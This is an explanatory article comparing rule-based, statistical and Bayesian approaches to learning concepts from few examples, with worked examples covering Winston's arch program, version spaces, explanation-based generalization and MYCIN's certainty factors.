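# Learning a Concept from a Few Examples: Rule-Based Systems, Statistical Machine Learning and Bayesian Learning Compared

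## The problem of learning from few examples, and three approaches to it

Concept learning means working out from examples which things belong to a category. Psychologists study how children and adults do it, and computer scientists have written programs for it since the 1960s. It is harder with only a handful of examples. Researchers call this few-shot learning, usually meaning one to five examples, or one-shot learning if there is only one. People learn this way all the time, but for most of the history of artificial intelligence computers did it badly. Researchers have tried to close the gap in three main ways: with explicit rules, with statistical methods that fit patterns to a lot of data, and with probability theory applied to prior knowledge.

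Suppose a parent points at a Labrador trotting across a park and says "dog" to a small child. The child has to decide what else the word refers to. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2011) lists some of the possibilities: all dogs, all Labradors, all mammals, all pets, all things with fur, all running things, all dogs except Chihuahuas. The Labrador fits all of them. If the parent also called a poodle trotting behind it "dog", that would rule out only "all Labradors". Young children nevertheless learn such words well, often from a few examples.

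In this literature, a concept is a category or rule that covers some things and not others, and its extension is the set of things it covers. The Labrador is a positive example, something the learner is told belongs to the concept. If the parent points at a cat and says it is not a dog, the cat is a negative example. Children get few negative examples. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, remarks that parents are very unlikely to say "look at that non-dog", although they may well correct a child who calls a cat a dog.

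### Why every learner needs a bias

A few examples settle very little about a concept. If the child's world contains only twenty animals, a concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2^20 possible extensions, a little over a million. Three positive examples fix three animals as members, which leaves 2^17, or 131,072, extensions that fit. Exactly half of these include any given animal that the parent has not yet named. More examples do not help the learner predict the animals that remain unlabeled. Even after nineteen animals have been labeled, two extensions remain, and only one of them includes the twentieth. A learner that treats all the fitting extensions alike can therefore repeat the labels it has heard but has no basis for predicting any others.

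So the learner has to favor some extensions over others before the examples give it any reason to. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another that fits the examples equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, state that inductive learning is impossible without constraints on the hypotheses the learner considers.

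Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorems show that, without strong assumptions, no single algorithm can solve all problems well. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...*, think it may matter little. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Nearly all possible sequences of a given length are close to the maximum complexity, meaning that no much shorter program could produce them, but such patternless data are very uncommon in the problems people care about. A general preference for simple answers could therefore work well on many of these problems. It would still be a bias, and it would not obviously help a child decide whether "dog" means dogs or pets.

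A learner's hypothesis space is the set of concepts it can consider. A bias can exclude a concept from this space, as when a child learning the word "dog" never considers the meaning "Labradors seen before noon", or it can give some concepts in the space more weight than others. Murphy points out that the distinction is not sharp, since giving a concept zero weight has the same effect as excluding it.

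### Ruling out a hypothesis and changing its probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do the ranking with numbers. It needs two ingredients for each hypothesis h. The prior, P(h), is the probability of h before the examples. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of seeing the data d if h is true. Multiply the two, then divide by the total of the same product over all the hypotheses in the space, and the result is the posterior, P(h | d), the probability of h after the examples:

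P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / (sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′)

Perfors and colleagues illustrate Bayes' rule with a friend, Sally, who is coughing. She may have a cold, heartburn or lung cancer, with priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A cold is likely to cause a cough (0.8), cancer is slightly more likely to (0.9), and heartburn seldom does (0.1). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 for the cold, 0.04 for heartburn and 0.09 for cancer. These add up to 0.53, so the posterior for a cold is 0.40 / 0.53, or about 75%. Cancer ends up less probable than a cold because its prior is low, and heartburn because it seldom causes a cough. Dividing by the total makes the posteriors add up to one, so raising the probability of one hypothesis lowers the combined probability of the others. Perfors and colleagues picture belief as a fixed mass that data move around the hypothesis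 space.

The same arithmetic works for concepts. Suppose the child considers only two hypotheses, "dogs", with a prior of 0.6, and "animals", with a prior of 0.4. Suppose also, at first, that the likelihood is 1 if a hypothesis fits the example and 0 if it does not. The Labrador fits both, so the products are still 0.6 and 0.4, and ten thousand more Labradors would not change them. Then the parent points at a cat and says it is not a dog. "Animals" now has a likelihood of 0, so its posterior falls to 0 and the posterior of "dogs" rises to 1.

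This is hypothesis elimination, which learns only by discarding candidates that an example contradicts, so the probabilities add almost nothing. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum (1998) calls the scheme "weak Bayes", and Murphy notes its main weakness, that the relative weights of the surviving hypotheses do not depend on the number of examples. The scheme also cannot tolerate mislabeled examples. If the parent mistakenly called the next cat a dog, "dogs" would fall to zero as well, and the child would have no hypothesis left. "Animals", already at zero, could not recover, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

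Now suppose the child assumes that the parent gets one label in twenty wrong. When the parent says that the cat is not a dog, the likelihood is 0.95 under "dogs" and 0.05 under "animals". Multiplying these by the priors of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.57 and 0.02, so "dogs" rises to about 97% and "animals" drops to about 3% but is not ruled out. A second cat with the same label raises "dogs" to 99.8%. If the parent instead calls the second cat a dog, the two examples cancel and the child returns to 60% and 40%. Evidence accumulation is this growth or shift in confidence as examples arrive, including when an example contradicts none of the remaining candidates.

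However, allowing for mistakes does not help the learner choose between "dogs" and "animals" after seeing ten thousand Labradors, because the examples are equally probable under both hypotheses. To learn from examples that fit both, the learner needs a reason to expect them more under one hypothesis than under the other. The usual reason is an assumption that examples are drawn at random from the concept itself. Each example that fits both hypotheses then favors the narrower one, which is known as the size principle.

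### Three approaches

The three approaches differ in where they store prior knowledge and in what an example changes. American Scientist's *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), a review of a book by the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, describes the history of research on the mind using a similar division into rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability theory.

A rule-based system is a program that stores its knowledge as explicit if-then rules or logical descriptions. People can carry out the rules by hand. In the 1950s, before the theorem-proving program Logic Theorist had run on any machine, Herbert Simon gave his wife, his children and some graduate students cards containing parts of the program, and they worked through proofs by following the cards. In some rule-based systems, an expert writes all the rules, and a new example has no effect until a person edits them. In others,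 the program builds the description itself, keeps it while the examples agree with it, and revises or discards it when an example contradicts it.

Much of a rule learner's prior knowledge is in its vocabulary, the list of properties and relations that a rule may mention. A program with only "square" and "red" in its vocabulary can form "square and red" and a few other combinations. *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning* (Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter, 2023) describes how John Snow worked out what separated the Londoners who had cholera in 1854 from those who did not. He had to think of a new property, the use of water from one particular pump. A rule learner whose vocabulary covered only age, trade and diet could have tried every combination of them without finding it.

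Statistical machine learning adjusts the numbers in a general model to fit data, so that the model predicts new cases. The best-known models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, describe the ordinary procedure. The weights start at some initial values, usually random. After each example, the training procedure adjusts them so that the network would do slightly better on that example. After a great many such steps, the network may do the task well. The procedure keeps no list of candidate concepts, so an example cannot rule one out. A conflicting example shifts the weights partway toward values that fit it, and later examples may shift them back.

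A neural network gets some prior knowledge from its design, starting weights and training procedure, but most of what it knows after training comes from its data. McCoy and Griffiths call the inductive biases of standard networks weak and blame this for the networks' poor results when data are scarce. Goldblum and colleagues, however, hold that the biases of neural networks suit real-world problems well. Both can be right, because a bias that suits most real data may still be far too general to choose between "dogs" and "pets" from one Labrador. Tenenbaum raises a further difficulty for many statistical methods in the child's situation, which is that a method that only learns to tell members from non-members cannot begin until it has seen some non-members.

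Bayesian learning makes its prior knowledge explicit in the hypothesis space and the prior over it. Each example changes the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule. Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, adds a third component to the prior and the likelihood, which he calls hypothesis averaging. To judge whether a new object belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that cover it, so it doesn't have to choose a single hypothesis. After the first cat, the child who allowed for slips would give a poodle a 100% probability of belonging to the concept, since both hypotheses cover poodles, and a horse about 3%, since only "animals" covers horses.

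Somebody has to supply a Bayesian learner's hypothesis space and prior, or the learner has to acquire them from earlier experience. Murphy calls this subjective element a source of controversy, because a child and a mathematics professor with different priors will draw different conclusions from the same examples. McCoy and Griffiths, who are sympathetic to Bayesian models, concede that it is hard in practice to specify hypotheses that are flexible enough to capture large natural datasets and still feasible to compute with.

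### One task, several traditions

In the 1970s, "learning from examples" was the name for programs that induce explicit descriptions, which may confuse readers who know the phrase from neural networks. The title of Patrick Winston's 1970 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, reflects the older usage. Researchers in Bayesian concept learning took up the same task in the 1990s. Tenenbaum, also at MIT, presented his 1998 paper as an attempt to narrow the gap between human and machine concept learning. He kept the older search for hypotheses that fit the examples and added a way to weigh those that remained.

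As this shared ancestry would suggest, some systems belong to two approaches at once. The child with likelihoods of 1 and 0 was formally Bayesian but behaved like a program that discards rules. The hypotheses in a Bayesian model can also be logical rules, and Perfors and colleagues count this freedom to choose the representation among the framework's main attractions. The American Scientist review helps explain why the categories overlap. Rules and neural networks describe how a mind represents and processes information, while probability theory addresses what to believe when evidence is incomplete, so a designer can address both questions in one system.

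McCoy and Griffiths write down a Bayesian prior over simple artificial languages, draw many languages from it, and train a neural network on one after another. This gives the network starting weights that let it learn a new language of that kind quickly. Training on many related tasks to learn the next one faster is called meta-learning. The trained network contains no explicit prior or list of hypotheses, yet its bias came from a Bayesian model. How a system responds to examples is therefore more informative than a label such as "neural" or "Bayesian", and four questions help describe that response.

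1. What does the learner do after one example? It may generalize widely, stick to near copies of what it has seen, spread its bets over several hypotheses, or be unable to start.
2. What happens after further examples that agree with the first? An eliminating learner stands still unless the new example contradicts some other candidate. A learner that accumulates evidence can grow more confident, provided that its likelihoods differ between the hypotheses that fit.
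3. What happens after an example that conflicts? The learner may drop a hypothesis for good, lower its probability, shift some weights a little, or wait for a person to rewrite a rule. Much depends on whether it allows for wrong labels.
4. Where did the prior knowledge come from? A programmer may have written it in, an expert may have supplied it in interviews, or the learner may have extracted it from a mass of earlier data. In the last case the few examples that the learner needs today follow a great many that it needed before. Kemp and colleagues argue that people, too, acquire some of their constraints through learning, though others must be innate.

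## Winston's arch program and version spaces: discarding rules that do not fit

Winston's 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned what an arch is from a few scenes built from toy blocks. He published an account of it in 1975. By "arch" he meant two upright blocks with a third resting across them. The program built its own description of an arch and revised it whenever a new scene didn't fit.

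### Learning "arch" from near misses

The program compared descriptions of scenes rather than pictures. Each description was a network with a node for each block and labeled links for the relations between blocks. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a later reconstruction at the University of Edinburgh and gives a sample arch with three blocks, a, b and c. Blocks a and b are standing, c is lying, a is to the left of b, and both a and b support and touch c. The description leaves out how tall the blocks are and what they are made of, so the program could not form a rule about either.

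In *Learning*, a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston went through a typical lesson. The teacher starts with an arch with a white brick on top, and the program takes the whole description of that arch as its first model of an arch. The teacher then shows five more scenes.

1. The top brick no longer rests on the posts, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The new description differs from the model only in lacking the "support" links, so the program changes them in the model to "must support".
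2. The top is back in place but the posts touch each other. This is not an arch either, so the program adds "must not touch".
3. The top is red, and the teacher says this is an arch. The model now allows a red or white top.
4. The top is blue, and this is an arch too. If blocks come only in red, white and blue, the model now allows any color.
5. The top is a wedge, and this is still an arch. The program has a hierarchy in which bricks and wedges are blocks, blocks are toys, and toys are physical objects. It makes the smallest move that fits, to "brick or wedge".

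The first two of these scenes are near misses, negative examples that differ from the current model in only one respect. A near miss turns a relation into a requirement or a prohibition. In Winston's scheme, near misses always narrow the model, while positive examples either widen it or leave it unchanged. He contrasted this approach with neural networks and other methods that need thousands of trials and learn very little from each.

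The program could learn this much from a near miss because the teacher had already isolated the reason it was not an arch. If the first non-arch had lacked support and also had touching posts, the program could not have told which difference ruled it out. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, gives this as one reason Winston allowed only near misses as negative examples. Positive examples may differ from the model in any number of ways, because the program can relax every condition that the new arch breaks.

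The teacher also made it easier to match the blocks. Before the program can list differences, it has to pair each block in the new scene with one in the model. Three blocks can be paired in six ways, but ten can be paired in more than three and a half million. Porter notes that Winston set this problem aside by expecting the teacher to show scenes with few differences.

### Two boundaries instead of one description

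After the first arch, Winston's model contained a white top and supporting posts, but nothing in it showed that the color was incidental and the support essential. In 1977, Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, proposed keeping two descriptions of the concept instead of one. The lower bound describes what the examples have shown the concept to cover, and the upper bound describes the most it could still cover.

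Bundy's reconstruction uses this idea, and his documentation includes an example about touching. Two blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". Suppose the post and the top marry in every arch so far. The lower bound is then "marry", while the upper bound still allows any relation. If the post and the top abut in a new scene, the scene falls between the bounds. If the teacher calls it an arch, the lower bound rises to "touching". Otherwise, the upper bound drops to "marry". The program has learned the concept when the two bounds coincide.

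Positive examples move only the lower bound, and negative examples move only the upper bound. Young and colleagues show that the result therefore does not depend on the order of the examples, and that a program which sees all the positive examples first never has to undo a choice. They argue that Winston's program was an attempt at this strategy. The psychologists Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had described a simpler form of it in 1956.

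Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, gave the method its general form in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His version space is the set of all hypotheses in the hypothesis space that fit every example so far. One hypothesis is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. The program stores only the most specific members of the version space, called the boundary S, and the most general members, called the boundary G. All the other members lie between these boundaries, so the program doesn't need to list them.

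Mitchell's candidate elimination procedure updates the boundaries after each example. After a positive example, the program drops any hypothesis in G that does not cover it and widens S just enough to cover it. After a negative example, the program drops any hypothesis in S that covers it and narrows G just enough to exclude it. A narrowed hypothesis in G must still cover the earlier positive examples, and the program deletes it if another member of G is more general.

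### A version space traced by hand

Suppose a set of toy blocks comes in three shapes (brick, wedge and ball), three colors (red, white and blue) and two sizes, which makes 18 kinds of block. The teacher has "red bricks" in mind. The learner considers only conjunctions, which are lists of conditions joined by "and". A question mark means that an attribute can have any value, so (brick, red, ?) covers red bricks of either size. There are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 such hypotheses, plus one that covers nothing, for a total of 49. At the start, S contains the hypothesis that covers nothing, and G contains (?, ?, ?), which covers every block.

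| Example | In the concept? | S, most specific | G, most general | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large red brick | Yes | (brick, red, large) | (?, ?, ?) | 8 |
| 2. Large blue ball | No | (brick, red, large) | (brick, ?, ?) and (?, red, ?) | 6 |
| 3. Small red brick | Yes | (brick, red, ?) | (brick, ?, ?) and (?, red, ?) | 3 |
| 4. Small red wedge | No | (brick, red, ?) | (brick, ?, ?) | 2 |
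| 5. Small white brick | No | (brick, red, ?) | (brick, red, ?) | 1 |

The first example changes S from matching nothing to an exact description of that block. The second shows that (?, ?, ?) is too general. The learner can exclude the blue ball by requiring a brick or by requiring red, so G splits into those two rules. Requiring a small block would also exclude the ball, but it would exclude the first example too. The third example shows that size does not matter. The red wedge then eliminates "anything red", the white brick eliminates "any brick", and the boundaries meet.

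The learner can use the version space before it has finished learning. After the third example, all three remaining hypotheses reject a white wedge, so the learner can reject it too, although it has never seen one. The hypotheses disagree about the small white brick, which one of them accepts and two reject.

Now suppose that the teacher shows another large red brick instead of going on to the fourth example. Both boundaries already allow for it, so neither moves, just as ten thousand Labradors could not separate "dogs" from "animals". A white wedge, given as a negative example, would also leave both boundaries in place. In such cases, Bundy's program displays a message that the evidence is already known. Later experiments found that people in a similar position, by contrast, grow more confident.

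### What a good teacher is worth

The same arithmetic shows why near misses are useful. After the large red brick, eight hypotheses remain, because each of its three attributes may or may not matter. A large red ball differs from the brick only in shape. Four of the eight hypotheses require a brick, so the learner discards half of the hypotheses whichever answer the teacher gives. A small blue ball differs from the brick in all three attributes. If the teacher rejects it, the learner can discard only (?, ?, ?).

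The gap between informative and uninformative examples widens quickly as the number of attributes grows. With twenty attributes, one positive example leaves 2^20 hypotheses, a little over a million. Twenty more examples, each changing a different attribute of the first, are enough to find the right one. A negative example that differs in all twenty attributes would remove only one hypothesis. The learner could construct the twenty examples itself if someone labelled them.

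If the examples come in no helpful order, a program can still search for a description that separates the positives from the negatives, but it usually needs more examples. Winston described such a program by Ryszard Michalski, which took all its examples at once and looked for descriptions of soybean diseases. It widened and narrowed descriptions in much the same ways as the arch program. According to Winston, the results were better than the plant pathology books. He thought the batch method suited practical problems like this one, and that the one-at-a-time method deserved more attention as a model of how people learn, since they cannot hold many examples in memory.

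The boundaries can also become too large to store. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, considers scenes like Winston's. A concept there has a form such as "there are distinct objects x, y and z such that x supports z and y supports z". Even with two objects in each scene and only yes-or-no attributes, both S and G can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Deciding whether any concept of this form fits the examples is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Haussler shows that the difficulty comes from the computation, not from a shortage of examples. If the number of objects per scene is fixed, the difficulty disappears when the learner may also ask whether a hypothesis falls entirely within the teacher's concept. Questions to a teacher can therefore reduce computation as well as the number of examples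 needed.

### Wrong labels and missing concepts

All this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose the teacher mislabels the third example, saying that the small red brick is not in the concept. The learner then permanently discards the three hypotheses that cover it, including the correct one, (brick, red, ?).

Whether the learner detects the mistake depends on which examples the teacher happens to show next. If the teacher shows another small red brick and labels it correctly, the three remaining rules all fail and the version space is empty, so the learner at least has a sign that something is wrong. But if the teacher instead rejects a large red wedge and a large white brick, only (brick, red, large) remains. The boundaries meet, and the learner settles on large red bricks with no sign of a mistake. Bundy writes that his own program, when given contradictory evidence, will try to go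 back and change an earlier choice "and then collapse in a heap".

The version space can become empty even when every label is correct, if the learner's hypothesis space cannot express the concept. For example, no conjunction in that space expresses "red or white bricks". After a large red brick and a large white brick are labelled positive, S becomes (brick, ?, large). That hypothesis also covers large blue bricks, so the version space becomes empty when the teacher labels one negative. Winston's program could have handled this concept because its descriptions allowed "red or white", but every such language leaves some concepts inexpressible.

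Keeping hypotheses that get one or two examples wrong would make the learner more robust but much slower, since a single near miss would no longer be enough to discard a hypothesis. Later systems attach probabilities to rules, which allows rules to have exceptions.

### Why an eliminator that admits everything cannot generalize

The 18 kinds of block have 2^18 = 262,144 possible subsets, and the learner above considered only 49 of them. A learner that considers them all leaves out no concept, but every unlabeled kind of block is then a tie, as every unlabeled animal was for the child with twenty animals. Mitchell showed why the ties arise. Suppose the teacher has accepted three kinds of block and rejected two.

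1. The most specific hypothesis that fits is the set of exactly the three accepted kinds. The most general is the set of everything except the two rejected kinds. The boundaries do no more than repeat the labels.
2. Choose any of the 13 kinds that the teacher has not labeled, say the blue wedge in the small size. Take any surviving hypothesis that includes it.
3. Make a copy of that hypothesis that differs only in leaving out the small blue wedge. Because every subset is in the hypothesis space, the copy is there too.
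4. The copy agrees with the original on all five labeled kinds, so it has also survived.
5. The survivors therefore form pairs that disagree about the small blue wedge. There are 2^13 = 8,192 of them, and the vote is 4,096 to 4,096. The same holds for each of the other 12 kinds.

The smaller learner could reject an unseen white wedge only because it assumed that the concept was one of its 49 hypotheses. Given that assumption and correct labels, the rejection follows by deduction, because the true concept is among the remaining hypotheses and any classification they all share must be correct. Candidate elimination has no other inductive bias, provided that it classifies an object only when all the remaining hypotheses give the same classification.

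Mitchell's argument applies only to a learner that treats all the remaining subsets alike. A learner that gave some subsets more weight than others could break the ties.

### Learning "cup" from one example and a theory

A learner can learn more from one example if it has a theory of the subject. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method in which the program first proves that the example belongs to the concept and then keeps only the features that the proof used. The method takes four inputs, which in the paper's "cup" example are as follows.

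- The goal concept is a definition of a cup by its function. A cup is anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- The training example is a particular cup. It is light and belongs to Edgar, and it has a color, a handle, a flat bottom and a concavity that points upward.
- The domain theory has three rules. A light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with an upward-pointing concavity is an open vessel.
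- The last input, the operationality criterion, specifies which terms the learned definition may use. Here they must be structural features that a program could recognize by sight, so "liftable" is not allowed but "has a handle" is.

In the first step, the program builds the proof. Edgar's cup is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable, and its upward-pointing concavity makes it an open vessel, so it is a cup. The proof does not use the cup's owner or color. In the second step, the program works backward through the proof to find the general conditions under which each step would still hold. Here it only has to replace Edgar's cup with a variable, which gives the rule that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity is a cup.

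The second step can do more than this. In another of their examples, a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits on an end table. Under the theory, an object is safe to stack on a heavier one, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 unless the program has other information. The program derives from this one example the rule that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 is safe to put on an end table. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program that only compared examples would have to consider vast numbers of simpler but irrelevant features before it tried a product of two measurements.

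Mitchell and colleagues present the method as a solution to the main weakness of learning by comparison, which is that it cannot justify its generalizations. Their method justifies a generalization with a proof, but the proof is only as reliable as the theory. The three rules and the functional definition already implied that Edgar's cup was a cup, and that anything else with the same four features would be one too. The program used the example to choose which consequence of its knowledge to work out. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that without the restriction on terms there would be nothing to learn, because the program could return the definition it started with.

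A second cup like Edgar's would lead to the same proof and change nothing. A light saucepan also has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity, so the learned definition covers it. If a saucepan should not count as a cup, the error would be in the definition or rules that people supplied, which neither of the method's two steps changes. The learned definition also excludes cups without handles, because the only rule about lifting requires a handle.

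The cup problem came from ANALOGY, a program that Winston and three colleagues published in 1983. Its theory was weaker because it had a library of described objects rather than general rules about lifting or stability. The library recorded what caused what, for example that a brick's flat bottom makes it stable and a suitcase's handle makes it liftable. The program explained the cup by analogy with these objects, which, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, gives a plausible explanation but not a proof. ANALOGY still generalized, on the implicit assumption that what held for one brick or suitcase held for everything with the same feature.

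## MYCIN: hand-written rules and certainty factors

Winston's program and the version-space methods build their own descriptions from examples. In MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, people wrote every rule. An expert system is a program that gives advice using knowledge that specialists have supplied. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues began work on MYCIN at Stanford University in 1972. The program asked a doctor about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis, worked out which organisms were the likely cause, and recommended drugs. By 1984 it had about 500 rules. One of them runs roughly as follows:

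> IF the organism is gram-positive (it keeps the dye in a standard laboratory stain), and it is round, and it grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. A value of 1 means the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 means it disproves the conclusion, and 0 means it has no bearing.

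### Why the rules did not use probabilities

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that DENDRAL, an earlier program for analyzing chemical compounds, had not needed certainty factors in its rules. But the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to".

The team first meant the numbers to be probabilities. Bayes' rule was already the usual method in diagnostic programs, but it requires many probabilities. Suppose a program covers 100 organisms and 50 yes-or-no findings. If the findings are independent once the organism is known, the program needs 5,000 conditional probabilities and 100 priors. Without that assumption, it needs a probability for every combination of findings, more than 10^15 for each organism. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, thought even the smaller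 set was unmanageable for most realistic problems.

The doctors also disliked what a probability implied. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that an expert might accept 0.7 for the streptococcus rule but refuse to treat the same findings as evidence of strength 0.3 against streptococcus. A certainty factor of 0.7 for streptococcus doesn't imply any evidence against it. The expert also had to supply only one number per rule, and some of the team preferred this to a sounder scheme that needed two or more.

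### Adding up clues about one patient

When two rules with positive certainty factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

x + y − xy

Two rules that support the same conclusion, each with a certainty factor of 0.6, give 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes 60% of that gap. A third rule of 0.6 raises the total to 0.936. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1. If a rule's premise is uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the premise's factor, so a 0.7 rule whose premise has a factor of 0.8 contributes 0.56. The program treats a premise with a factor of 0.2 or less as unknown.

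Weak clues add up quickly under this formula. Ten rules of 0.1 together reach 0.65, though none would pass the threshold alone. MYCIN originally totaled the supporting and opposing evidence separately and then subtracted, so one opposing rule could cancel most of the support from many others. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. In about 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence to (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)). With this formula, the same evidence gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

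### Counting one finding twice

MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors assumes that the second clue brings new information. Suppose one rule concludes that an organism is a staphylococcus, with a factor of 0.6, because it grows in clumps under the microscope. Another rule reaches the same conclusion, also with a factor of 0.6, because the laboratory's written report mentions clumps. If the technician wrote the report while looking at the same slide, there is only one finding, and the factor should stay at 0.6, but the formula raises it to 0.84.

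Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses news reports of the Chernobyl disaster to illustrate the problem. Radio, television and newspaper reports all announce thousands of deaths, but all three are based on one telephone interview. The certainty-factor calculation gives the same result as it would for three separate sources.

MYCIN's rule format made it easy to count the same evidence more than once. A premise could not be a plain list of alternatives, so experts usually split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If a patient had all three findings, all three certainty factors counted towards D, even if the expert had thought of A, B and C as signs of the same thing. Shortliffe insisted in his thesis that dependent evidence belongs in a single rule, but this required someone to notice the dependence.

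It can be hard to notice that pieces of evidence interact. In a 1976 memo, William Clancey, then a student on the project, gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. His rules gave 0.1 for rain if the forecast put the chance of rain at 20%, 0.1 if there were many clouds, and −0.9 if it was summer. Each rule looked reasonable alone. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula of the time gave −0.71, whereas Clancey's judgment was 0.5. Clouds and forecasts of rain are common in a Californian winter and rare in summer, so they are much stronger evidence of rain in summer. The 1977 formula would have given −0.88, even further from his judgment.

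### One patient's clues and many patients' outcomes

MYCIN accumulates evidence only about the current patient. In the same way, a child who already knows what dogs are might decide from a bark and a wagging tail that the animal behind a fence is a dog. Learning the word "dog" is a different task, because the examples have to change the child's idea of what counts as a dog.

Suppose MYCIN infers a streptococcus from the rule above, and a later test shows that the organism was something else. The rule's certainty factor would still be 0.7 for the next patient, and it would not change after a thousand such errors or a thousand correct diagnoses. MYCIN therefore learns no concept from its cases, whereas Winston's program would have revised its description after such an error.

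Past cases influenced some of the certainty factors, but only through the people who set them. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention a rule that related the cause of meningitis to the patient's age and took its factors from published studies of how common each disease was. Most factors were an expert's judgment. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had to adjust many of his factors until they worked with the formula and the threshold. His colleague Jan Aikins wondered in an email whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system, and she expected specialists elsewhere to disagree with Stanford's numbers. Yu answered that if they had data behind their disagreement, the team had better know about it.

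A program named TEIRESIAS made it easier to add rules. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes how it guided an expert through entering a rule in a restricted form of English. The expert still had to supply the new knowledge.

### What Adams and Heckerman found

Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined certainty factors in terms of probability. If evidence e raises the probability of a hypothesis h, the factor is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes:

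(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If e lowers the probability of h, the divisor is P(h) instead, so the certainty factor is minus the fraction of P(h) that e removes.

Adams showed that with this definition the formula x + y − xy follows from ordinary probability theory if the clues are independent. MYCIN's designers had therefore reinvented part of the theory they meant to avoid, along with restrictions they had not noticed. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and the first clue has a certainty factor of 0.7. The clue raises the probability to 8/11, eight times the prior. If a second clue is independent of the first, both among patients with the disease and among patients in general, it multiplies the probability by the same amount whether or not the first clue is present. That amount can be at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the second clue's certainty factor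 must be below 0.04. An expert who writes rules one at a time cannot know this. Adams added that most researchers assumed independence only within each disease group, which avoids this particular restriction.

Adams also found that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Evidence that raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% has a factor of 0.5, since it removes half the remaining doubt. Evidence that raises another from 20% to 80% has a factor of 0.75. MYCIN would rank the second hypothesis higher, although it is less probable.

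A more basic fault appears when the evidence conflicts. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that the definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions that combine them. In his example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 40%, and two clues have certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Under the definition, applying the favorable clue first raises the probability to 82%, and the unfavorable one halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. The combining functions give the same answer in either order, so they cannot match the definition.

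Heckerman replaced the definition of certainty factors, starting from the properties that MYCIN's developers had wanted them to have, such as that the order of the evidence should not matter. He showed that any factor with these properties and a probabilistic interpretation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Many such factors are possible, and they combine by different formulas. One of them equals (λ − 1) / λ for supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of λ, and it combines by MYCIN's formula, x + y − xy. A factor of 0.6 then means a ratio of 2.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent clues, so two such clues have a combined ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which converts back to a factor of 0.84, the same result as MYCIN's formula gives. If the disease had a prior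 probability of 10%, one such clue would raise it to 22% and two would raise it to 41%, so counting the same clue twice would nearly double the probability without any new evidence.

MYCIN's other function, which multiplies factors along a chain of rules, has no such interpretation, and Heckerman proposed a replacement. Even for x + y − xy, the interpretation holds only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The network of rules must also be a tree, so that no finding reaches a conclusion by two routes. Heckerman thought such assumptions rarely held in practice, and MYCIN's own network was not a tree.

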